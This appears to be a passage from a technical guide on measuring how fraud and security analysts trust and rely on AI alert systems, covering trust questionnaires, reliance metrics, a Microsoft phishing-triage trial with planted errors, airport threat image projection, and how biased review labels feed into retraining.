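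Each record name would link to the relevant entry. A program can check that the entry exists and that the numbers match, but a real record may still not support the claim. On synthetic data, Torres and colleagues report scores of 0.98 for citation validity and 0.88 for how well the evidence supported the claims. They also test whether the explanation depends on the evidence by removing or changing an important fact and running the system again. If the system still cites a deleted transfer, or gives the same reasons without it, an operator should not treat those reasons as the basis for the verdict.

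People should then check a sample of summaries, including some that passed the automatic tests. The sample has to be fairly large to rule out uncommon errors. If reviewers find no errors in 20 summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If they find none in 300, the limit is about 1%.

A random sample can also contain very few false alerts. At OCBC's 89% precision, 20 alerts would include about two false ones, so the bank would need to sample false alerts separately to find out how often its summaries present evidence of innocence as suspicious.

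## Measuring trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

An operator can measure analysts' trust in an alert system with questionnaires, and their reliance on it by recording what they do with its alerts. The two measures often give different results, so an operator needs to know what each can show.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 statements about a system, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". Researchers usually cite a journal article from 2000 for the questionnaire, but *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) had already described how it was built.

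Jian and colleagues started from words rather than from people's experience of a machine. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped them collect 96 words related to trust, and 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. In a further study, participants compared words in pairs. The team then sorted the words into 12 clusters and wrote a statement for each cluster. Expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, object that the team never reported how it turned words into statements and may not have tested the statements at all.

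Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the words some people rated closest to trust were those others rated furthest from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. That result concerns the meaning of words, however, and someone can still trust a system in some respects while distrusting it in others.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested a trust questionnaire on 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system working well and the other failing. A model with a single trust score failed all three measures of fit that the researchers relied on, while a model with separate scores for trust and distrust passed two of them. The researchers recommend averaging responses to the five distrust statements and the seven trust statements separately. A report from the Army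 Research Laboratory also re-analysed trust data with two scores.

The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70 in the video study, but much of that came from the contrast between good and bad videos. The paper's effect sizes imply a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who watched the same kind of video. This weaker correlation doesn't prove that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. All the distrust statements are worded negatively, and Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people who misread or skip over negative statements could produce the same pattern.

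Scoring trust and distrust separately is safer than combining them, because it takes no extra effort and a single average can hide a large difference. A new analyst with no real opinion yet might give every statement a 2, while an experienced analyst might give every statement a 6 because the system is good at spotting stolen cards and bad at spotting scams. The single score reverses the distrust answers before averaging, so the new analyst gets 3.7 and the experienced one 4.3, and both look neutral.

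The questionnaire detects large differences between systems. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.6 when it answered correctly and 2.0 when it made mistakes such as saying that the sky was brown. A fall in precision from 20% to 15% would be much harder for analysts to notice.

Some later questionnaires measure more aspects of trust. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) describes a 19-statement questionnaire that Körber published in 2019. Its statements cover reliability, clarity ("The system state was always clear to me") and the people behind the system ("The developers are trustworthy"). *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) separates trust based on reasoning from trust based on feeling, a distinction that probably matters more for a conversational agent than for a fraud score.

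*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cut the 12 statements to three for repeated use. It also tested the full version in two studies, each with 270 people who read a short description of an AI system. Trust scores and a few background measures together explained more than 70% of the variation in how strongly people said they would follow the system. But people reported their trust and their intentions in one sitting and had only read about the system, so the result concerns stated intentions, not behaviour.

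In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the 12-statement questionnaire biases people towards positive answers. If it does, a score of 5 out of 7 is weak evidence of high trust, and an operator would learn more from changes in scores over time or differences between teams.

Researchers can use a questionnaire to learn whether analysts find a system confusing or suspect its designers' motives, which they could not learn from a record of decisions. Because none of the questionnaire's statements is about a particular alert, the answers don't show whether analysts accept the right alerts.

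### Agreement, switching and relative reliance

To measure reliance in detail, researchers usually ask for two decisions on each case, one before the person sees the system's verdict and one after. Suppose two fraud analysts, Ana and Ben, review the same 200 past payments with known outcomes. They first judge on their own whether each payment is fraudulent or legitimate. Then they see the system's verdict, which is right on 120 payments and wrong on 80, and can change their decision. For simplicity, assume that their first decisions are identical and that neither changes a decision that matches the system's verdict.

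| First decision | System's verdict | Payments | Ana's final decision matches the system | Ben's final decision matches the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 18 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All | | 200 | 150 | 150 |

The next table applies the common measures to these results.

| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
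|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the verdict ÷ all decisions | 75% | 75% |
| Switching | Decisions changed to match the verdict ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 50% | 50% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong verdicts followed ÷ all wrong verdicts | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| Under-reliance | Right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Relative AI reliance | Initially wrong decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all initially wrong decisions that met right advice | 80% | 50% |
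| Relative self-reliance | Initially right decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all initially right decisions that met wrong advice | 70% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 77% | 65% |

Ana and Ben both started with 70% accuracy. The system's advice made Ana more accurate and Ben less accurate, but the two analysts look the same if we measure only agreement and switching.

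The two relative measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They exclude the 100 payments on which the analyst and the system initially agreed. If an analyst approves a payment, sees that the system also classified it as legitimate, and approves it again, the record cannot show whether the analyst relied on the system or ignored it.

Neither relative measure means much without the other. Someone who never switches scores 100% on relative self-reliance and 0% on relative AI reliance. If a person switches equally often after right and wrong advice, the two measures add up to 100%, as Ben's do. Ana's add up to 150% because she switched after 80% of the right verdicts and only 30% of the wrong ones.

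The experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures looks less favourable by this sum. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and gave them advice that was wrong half the time. Some participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted influential words.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum | Change in accuracy after advice |
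|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% | −1.6 points |
| Advice and explanation | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% | +2.5 points |

People without explanations kept their own answer after 71.9% of wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that they were good at recognising it. But they also kept their answer after 70% of right advice, so they were mostly reluctant to switch. People with explanations were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. The increase in relative AI reliance, the share of right advice that people switched to, was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

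An intervention can improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A combined score can hide such problems. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

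If analysts give a probability and not a yes-or-no decision, the operator can use the weight of advice, one of the measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

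An analyst who first estimates the chance of fraud at 20%, sees a score of 80% and revises the estimate to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Like switching, this measure doesn't show whether the advice deserved that weight.

The relative measures need a lot of cases. Ana's relative self-reliance of 70% is based on the 60 of her 200 payments where her first decision was right and the advice was wrong, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80%. A more accurate system would produce even fewer such payments.

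### When analysts see the alert first

In a live queue, the analyst knows about the alert before looking at the payment. There is no first decision made without the alert, so the operator cannot calculate either relative measure directly. Simple over-reliance is also hard to interpret. If analysts decline 25% of the legitimate payments that the system flags, some of those payments may have looked suspicious enough to be declined without an alert.

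A comparison group solves part of this problem. The operator randomly assigns each payment to an analyst who sees the system's verdict or to one who doesn't. Suppose that analysts who don't see it decline 60% of the frauds and 15% of the legitimate payments, while those who see an alert decline 75% of the frauds and 25% of the legitimate payments. Only 10 percentage points of that 25% are due to the alert.

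The same figures give estimates of both relative measures, provided an alert never leads anyone to approve a payment they would otherwise have declined. Analysts miss 40% of the frauds without an alert and 25% with one, so relative AI reliance is (40 − 25) ÷ 40, or 37.5%. They correctly approve 85% of the legitimate payments without an alert and 75% with one, so relative self-reliance is 75 ÷ 85, or about 88%.

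These estimates are for the group. An analyst would have to review many payments of both kinds for an individual estimate to be reliable. Hiding the verdict also achieves little if analysts know that they only see flagged payments, so the operator has to mix unflagged payments into the test.

### Relying too often and choosing the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows a system from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the system's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. Ana and Ben both have a reliance level of 50%, but Ben follows the system on the wrong payments.

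The framework compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how often each recommendation is right in such cases, and must choose one of the two. Suppose 50 of the 100 initial disagreements concern new customer accounts, and the system is right in 35 of them. The other 50 concern old accounts, and the system is right in only five.

When the system and the analyst disagree, the ideal decision-maker would follow the system on new accounts and the analyst's first decision on old ones, which gives 35 + 45 = 80 right decisions. Adding the 80 payments that both got right from the start brings the total to 160, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score of the better party alone, which here is the analyst's 140, compared with the system's 120. Combining their judgements well could therefore add at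 most 20 right decisions.

Guo and colleagues then work out the best score that anyone could achieve at the person's own reliance level, and divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at that reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at that reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The table adds a third analyst, Cara, who follows the system in all 50 disagreements about new accounts and in 30 of those about old accounts.

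| Analyst | Reliance level | Right decisions | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 154 | 160 | 0% | 30% |
| Ben | 50% | 130 | 160 | 0% | 150% |
| Cara | 80% | 136 | 136 | 120% | 0% |

A total loss above 100% means that the analyst would have done better without the system. Ben and Cara are similarly accurate but need different help. Cara should follow the system less often. Ben already follows it at the best rate, so telling him to trust it less would not address his problem. He needs to learn that its verdicts on old accounts are usually wrong, or to see evidence that makes this obvious.

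An operator can score outcomes in dollars instead of counting correct decisions. The best level of reliance may then change because, as under the cost rule, even a small chance of fraud can justify acting if missing the fraud would cost enough.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the law school admission questions that Bansal and colleagues had used. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance cancelled the benefit of explanations. The reanalysis suggests that simply making people more sceptical would have helped only slightly.

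They also re-examined Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, in which the AI far outperformed people working alone. Even an ideal decision-maker gained little from adding the participants' judgments to the AI's, so people and AI together had almost no chance of outperforming the AI alone, whatever explanation the study tested.

A third reanalysis used an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Testing analysts by asking for a first decision may therefore make their reliance look better than it is in a live queue.

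The hardest part of the method is estimating the benchmark. Almost every payment is unique, so an operator cannot measure directly from past data how often the system is right on payments exactly like it. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal decision-maker knew how each case had turned out, which gives an upper limit on the benchmark. They then confirmed their conclusions by grouping similar cases. The choice of method can matter in small samples. With perfect hindsight, the benchmark in the example would be 180, and Ana would have a reliance loss of 25% and a discrimination loss of 40%, partly because she did not know things that no analyst could have known. An operator should instead group payments by a few facts that analysts can see, and check the groups on data not used to define them.

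### Competing definitions and mixed results

In an April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. They found 22, and the definitions vary so much that results with the same label may not be comparable. Ten studies measured only whether the final decision followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used the relative measures, and the remaining two assessed whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

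Suppose Ana approves a fraudulent case, the system also classifies it as legitimate, and she keeps her decision. The approach based on final decisions counts this as over-reliance. The relative measures exclude it, and the approach based on influence labels it "detrimental reliance".

Ana's over-reliance rate depends on how the operator calculates it. She ended up agreeing with 47.5% of the system's wrong verdicts. Counting only the wrong verdicts where her first decision was right, the rate is 30%, or 100% minus her relative self-reliance. The formula in the review's appendix gives 18%, because it divides the right decisions she abandoned by all her initial disagreements with the system. Anyone comparing a vendor's figure with their own therefore needs to know which denominator the vendor used.

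Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly online workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Most of the 22 measured reliance in a single session. In 20 studies, at least some participants made a decision before seeing the advice, which people reviewing a fraud queue rarely do.

Of the interventions in these studies, seven improved appropriate reliance, five worsened it and six had no effect. Making people think before they accept advice helped, as did a second opinion. Feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. These counts are only a rough guide, because they weight small and large studies equally. The negative group also includes difficult tasks and poor first impressions of the system, which nobody would use to improve reliance.

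### Why trust scores and behaviour diverge

Trust scores have some relationship with behaviour. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system agreed with its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so their answers explained only 18% of the variation in agreement. People who based more of their decisions on the underlying evidence gave the system lower scores. An operator who tried to raise those scores could therefore discourage the checking that catches false alerts.

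Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. In the hotel review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance by nine points, but average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without. Explanations made the merchant's fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions.

One reason is that a trust score is a single opinion about a system, while reliance consists of many separate decisions. Even if Ana and Ben both rated the system 5 out of 7 and followed it equally often, the operator would not know that Ben followed it on the wrong payments.

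People also have reasons other than trust to follow or reject advice. An analyst may accept alerts from a system they distrust because their employer punishes missed fraud more than needless declines. Another may trust the system but overrule it because the customer has just phoned to confirm the order. An analyst who trusts the system but has more confidence in their own judgement will rarely change a decision to match its advice.

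Finally, people can agree with a system without relying on it. Ana agreed with the system on 150 payments, but she had already reached the same decision on her own for 100 of them. A trust score would predict those decisions poorly even if it perfectly predicted when she would change her mind.

### A minimum set of measures for an alert queue

For routine monitoring, an operator needs only five of the measures in this section: errors on correct alerts, errors on false alerts, escalations, time and total cost. The table shows them for two analysts, Dana and Eli, who each handle 600 alerts in a month, 100 of them correct. It also shows how often each analyst opened the customer's records, as a simple measure of cross-checking.

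| Measure | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds approved, out of 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Legitimate payments declined, out of 500 | 50 | 30 |
| Alerts escalated to a senior colleague | 48 | 12 |
| Analyst's average time per alert | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Alerts on which the analyst opened the customer's records | 90% | 60% |
| Total cost | $6,960 | $9,240 |

Dana and Eli each made 60 mistakes, so both were 90% accurate. The total uses assumed costs of $200 for an approved fraud, $20 for a needless decline, $1 for a minute of an analyst's time and $20 for an escalation. Dana was slower and escalated four times as often, which added $1,320 to her costs, but her mistakes cost $3,600 less than Eli's. Percent dollar regret, the merchant's measure, would also show the difference in lost revenue, but it leaves out the cost of review.

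A quick decision can mean that the check was easy or that someone skipped it, so the operator should report decision time separately for correct and false alerts, alongside the error rates and the share of records opened.

Escalated alerts need their own category because the analyst has neither followed nor rejected the system. Leaving them out of the reliance measures can inflate an analyst's score. Of the 60 payments on which Ana was right and the system wrong, she kept her decision on 42 and switched on 18. If she had escalated 12 of those 18, her relative self-reliance would appear to rise from 70% to 87.5% (42 ÷ 48), even though she would have kept no more of her right decisions. Reporting all three counts (42 kept, 6 switched and 12 escalated) avoids this problem.

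Every few months, the operator can add a test in which analysts record a first decision before seeing the system's verdict, to measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The operator can plant errors so that the test includes enough wrong verdicts. Analysts can easily complete the three-statement trust questionnaire in the same session. If trust scores fall while decisions stay good, the operator should ask analysts what has changed before trying to raise their trust.

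## Testing analysts with planted errors before and after launch

A trial can show whether analysts catch a system's mistakes only if the system makes some during the trial. An accurate system may make very few, so the people running the trial have to plant some.

Which errors to plant depends on which ones analysts rarely see. In the running example, five in six alerts are false, so analysts see many false alerts. But only 100 of the 97,610 payments the system passes each day are fraudulent, so someone checking passed payments at random would find about one missed fraud in every 976. At OCBC's 89% precision, false alerts are also uncommon, making up about 11 in every 100 alerts.

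### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The agent labels each email malicious or not malicious and writes a short explanation. The test emails came from Microsoft staff. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent labeled all 93 correctly.

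Those verdicts alone could not have shown whether analysts notice the agent's mistakes, so Bono reversed some of them and replaced their explanations with plausible ones for the wrong answer. For example, he gave a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. These changes planted ten false negatives and five false positives.

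Each of the 167 participants, all security analysts from outside Microsoft, judged 25 emails. The agent's verdict was correct for four malicious emails and 19 harmless ones. The other two verdicts were planted errors, one false negative and one false positive. Analysts earned between $35 and $85 for a good-faith effort, depending on speed and accuracy. Catching a malicious email added four points to the accuracy score, and clearing a harmless one added one point.

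| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Shown |

The Control and Blind groups differed only in the order of their emails, so comparing them shows the effect of order. The Blind and Aware groups had the same order, so comparing them shows the effect of the verdicts and explanations together. The trial cannot separate the effects of the verdicts and explanations because the Aware group saw both. That group also learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

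### Where the productivity gain came from

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. This figure is for a workflow in which the agent closes every email it considers harmless and analysts check only the rest, but nobody in the trial worked that way. The Aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the figure from their speed and accuracy on the ones the agent had called malicious.

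Most of the gain comes from removing harmless emails. If 11.8% of emails are malicious and the agent removes all the others, an analyst will find 8.5 times as many malicious emails per minute (1 ÷ 0.118) without working faster or more accurately. The measured gain was smaller partly because the Aware group spent longer on malicious emails. Bono applied the same calculation to the Blind group and attributed 83% of the gain to filtering and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

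| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to Control |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The figure of 6.5 is for an agent that makes no mistakes. In Microsoft's internal tests on large samples, precision and recall were close to 80%, so 5.0 is more realistic for this kind of queue. The perfect recall in the trial is based on only 11 malicious emails, so the true recall could be as low as about 72%.

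The productivity formula also leaves out malicious emails that the agent wrongly closes. It uses the agent's precision, the analysts' accuracy on flagged emails and the time they take, but not the agent's recall. An agent that closed half of all malicious emails could therefore get the same productivity score as one that closed none.

Bono reports recall separately. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch 70%, compared with 79% for the Control group. After adjusting for experience, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. The trial is too small to support that conclusion, and the estimated loss is larger than the change of 3 points either way that the paper had suggested as acceptable.

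The paper's other headline figure, a 77% improvement in accuracy, refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and assumes a perfect agent. Precision is then automatically 100%, because analysts can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and a perfect agent raises none. With an 80% accurate agent, the improvement was 48%.

### Whether analysts caught the planted errors

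| Planted error | Missed by Control | Missed by Aware | Difference | Simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 17% | 46% | +29 points | +12 to +46 |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 48% | 54% | +6 points | −13 to +25 |

Without the agent, analysts missed about one in six of the malicious emails used as planted false negatives. When the agent labeled those emails "not malicious" and gave a reason, analysts missed nearly half.

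Some of this increase could come from the order of the emails. The Aware group first reviewed the emails the agent had called malicious, then saw the planted false negative among 19 harmless emails, when they may have stopped expecting threats. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could show whether the order mattered, but the paper reports results on planted errors only for the Control and Aware groups.

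For false positives, Bono concludes that analysts "are not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The evidence is too weak for this. Each analyst saw one planted false positive, so the comparison rests on 56 answers in one group and 52 in the other. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 56 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.19

The 6-point difference, plus or minus 19 points, gives a range of −13 to +25. The agent may have made analysts better at rejecting false accusations, or it may have led a quarter of them to accept one they would otherwise have rejected. The planted false positives also came from only five emails, which nearly half of the Control group thought were malicious without any prompting. The results may therefore reflect those five emails as much as the agent's influence.

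Bono also reports that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group, which suggests they were investigating and not just accepting the verdict. But the Aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start, when people are still learning the task and tend to work more slowly.

The paper's table of times is mislabelled. It lists the Aware group's average time per email as 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the "full corpus", but an overall average cannot be higher than the averages for both types of email. The figures make sense if they are in minutes and the last one is the total for the whole queue. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each take 50 minutes. The same calculation for the Control group gives 57.5 minutes, close to the listed 56.9. The comparison of times therefore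 probably holds.

Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in a favourable result. Random assignment and pay for accuracy limit how much that interest could affect the data. It could affect the presentation more, in which Bono leads with the most favourable scenario and calls the efficiency gains "likely conservative". An independent team would need to repeat the trial with other emails before a buyer could rely on the size of the gains.

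### Planning a trial with planted errors

An operator planning a similar trial should use a realistic mix of cases. In airport baggage screening, people are more likely to miss rare targets than common ones, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. If half the payments in a trial are fraudulent, analysts may therefore look more vigilant than they are. They may instead look too lenient if they keep expecting the usual rate of fraud, as the merchant's analysts seem to have done. In a test of alerts, the share of frauds should match the system's live precision, which is 16.7% in the running example.

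Microsoft's three groups are a good model, and a fourth that sees verdicts without explanations would show what the explanations add. The operator should assign analysts to groups at random and report each group's results for each type of planted error.

The rate of planted errors should be as close as possible to the system's real error rate. If analysts who normally see one wrong verdict in 20 see one in four during a test, they may become more suspicious than they would be at work. In Microsoft's trial, the planted errors gave the agent the accuracy that the Aware group had been told to expect.

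Planted errors also have to look like real ones. The best source is the system's own past mistakes. If there are too few, the operator can reverse a correct verdict, borrow an explanation from a similar case, and check that the explanation fits the records. An alert with the explanation "new device" is too easy to reject when the login history shows three years of use, so it belongs in the test only if the system makes that mistake in practice.

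Airports have studied this problem because many of their X-ray systems occasionally insert a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners had reported recognising some of these images because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 such images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which raised the detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Without these flaws, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. A few unconvincing cases therefore have little effect on an average score, but they matter more in a trial that plants only one error per person.

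The sample size depends on the smallest effect that matters. Suppose the operator wants to detect a rise in missed errors from 48% to 58%, with an 80% chance of finding it and the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs this many planted errors:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.58 × 0.42) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 387

Microsoft's trial had just over 50 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 25 points. Giving each analyst ten planted errors reduces the number of people required, but one person's answers tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the number of answers needed per group rises by a factor of 1.9 (1 + 9 × 0.1) to about 735, or 74 analysts. With planted errors in 5% of cases, each analyst would review 200 cases, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each.

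Few fraud teams have that many analysts. A small team can still look for large effects, such as the 29-point rise in missed threats, or collect results over many months. It should report the interval with the difference, so nobody mistakes an inconclusive result for evidence of safety.

### How the effect changes with repeated use

Microsoft's analysts used the agent for less than an hour. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports a review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they gain experience of the system. The paper defines four effects that a longer trial should separate. The table shows invented results from the eighth week of a trial.

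| Analyst's experience of the system | Frauds caught in week 8 |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time this week | 86% |
| Has had it for all eight weeks | 78% |
| Had it for seven weeks and has just lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect is the difference between using the system for the first time and never having had it, which here is +6 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long use and first use, −8 points. Their sum is the global effect, −2 points, which is the difference between having the system throughout and never having it. The skilling effect is the difference between analysts who have just lost the system and those who never had it. Here it is −6 points, which suggests that analysts have become worse at working alone.

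If the initial effect were the same, a one-day trial would show a 6-point benefit and miss the later decline. An early loss followed by a gain would suggest that analysts need practice before using the system on real cases. The numbers alone would not explain a decline, because analysts might have begun either to accept every verdict or to ignore them all. Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend follow-up interviews. Planted errors would also help to tell these two causes apart.

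Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some analysts have the system throughout, some never have it, some gain it at staggered times, and some lose it at staggered times. A trial with four periods has eight such patterns, so it needs at least eight analysts, and far more for precise results.

A common, cheaper method is to show or hide the system at random for each case. But an analyst's decisions without the system may still reflect habits formed while using it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results if people gradually come to over-rely on the system, tire of its alerts or learn when to trust it. Their own design assumes that analysts don't influence each other and that the system stays the same. Both assumptions are doubtful for a fraud team that shares an office and regularly updates its model.

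### Planted cases in live work

Airport systems that insert stored threats into X-ray images show how an operator can keep testing people after launch. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the planted image removed. Besides measuring performance, the planted images let screeners see threats more often and give them feedback they would otherwise seldom get.

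Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of bag images. The researchers wanted to know how many each screener had to see before the score was reliable, meaning that differences between screeners' scores mostly reflected real differences in performance. About 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, so that 70% of the variation in scores was real. The Spearman–Brown formula predicted how reliability grew with more images:

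new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the factor by which the number of images increases. Doubling the images from 100 to 200 raises a reliability of 0.7 to 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a screener's score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. The number rose over the four years because screeners found more of the threats and their scores became more alike. The researchers therefore advise replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

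The scores also predicted how well screeners detected real objects. The airport sent people through security with hidden weapons and dummy bombs, and screeners found 79% of the items in these covert tests. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85%. But detection rates were higher for planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

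A fraud team could copy confirmed frauds, change the identifying details and add the copies to the queue. An analyst who handles 600 alerts a month sees 3,600 in six months, so 100 planted cases would make up about 2.8% of the work, almost the same rate as at the airport. The number of planted cases needed for a reliable score would depend on how hard the cases are and how much the analysts differ.

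Fraud teams would need to change the airport method in two ways. First, they should also plant legitimate payments, to catch analysts who decline too many. The airport scores counted only missed threats, so a screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score. Second, to test whether analysts rely too much on the system, they need to plant payments with a wrong verdict from it, such as a low fraud score on a copy of a real fraud. The airport's machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the planted images tested vigilance but not over-reliance.

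The software must also ensure that declining a planted case doesn't block a real customer's payment or freeze their account. Analysts should know that some cases are planted, as the airport's screeners did, but not which ones. Occasional covert tests are still useful, because an employee who tries to buy something with a test card tests the model and the threshold as well as the analyst.

### Reviewing cases that raised no alert

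Planted cases measure how well analysts review what they see, but not how much fraud the system misses. To measure that, someone has to review a random sample of payments that raised no alert.

A simple random sample is inefficient when fraud is rare. In the running example, reviewing 1,000 passed payments would turn up one fraud on average. If reviewers found one, the true number of missed frauds that day could be from about 2 to 540. The operator can learn more by reviewing payments just below the threshold at a higher rate. Among the 2,610 payments ranked immediately below it, 1.9% are fraudulent, so reviewing 500 of them would find about ten frauds. Each reviewed payment represents 5.2 payments in the group (2,610 ÷ 500), so the estimate is about 50 missed frauds in that group.

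Reviewing another 500 of the remaining 95,000 payments would usually uncover no fraud. Finding one would give an estimate of 190 missed frauds, when the true number is 50. Customer complaints provide evidence about those payments with less work, but they leave out frauds that no victim notices and mule accounts whose owners have no reason to complain.

Reviewers should not know that the system has cleared a case. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the planted false negatives, while those who saw a "not malicious" verdict caught only 54%. Bono cites this in support of automatically closing emails the agent judges not malicious, since analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. The result also shows that analysts are a useful check on the agent's misses when they don't know its verdict. An operator can preserve that check by mixing a few passed cases into the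 queue and hiding the verdict on every case in the sample.

### When analysts' decisions become training data

Many operators use past reviews to train the next version of a model. If the system influenced those reviews, its mistakes can enter the training data as correct answers.

Suppose seeing an alert raises the share of legitimate payments that analysts decline from 15% to 25%, as in the earlier comparison-group example. With 1,990 false alerts a day, about 200 more legitimate payments a day receive a "fraud" label. A new model trained on these labels will learn to flag similar payments. If the operator also tests the model on these labels, it will appear more accurate than it is, because some of the labels repeat the old model's errors.

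Missed frauds cause the opposite error. A payment that raises no alert normally gets no review, so it enters the training data as legitimate unless a customer complains. The next model then learns to classify similar frauds as legitimate. A phishing email that an agent closed by mistake would have the same effect.

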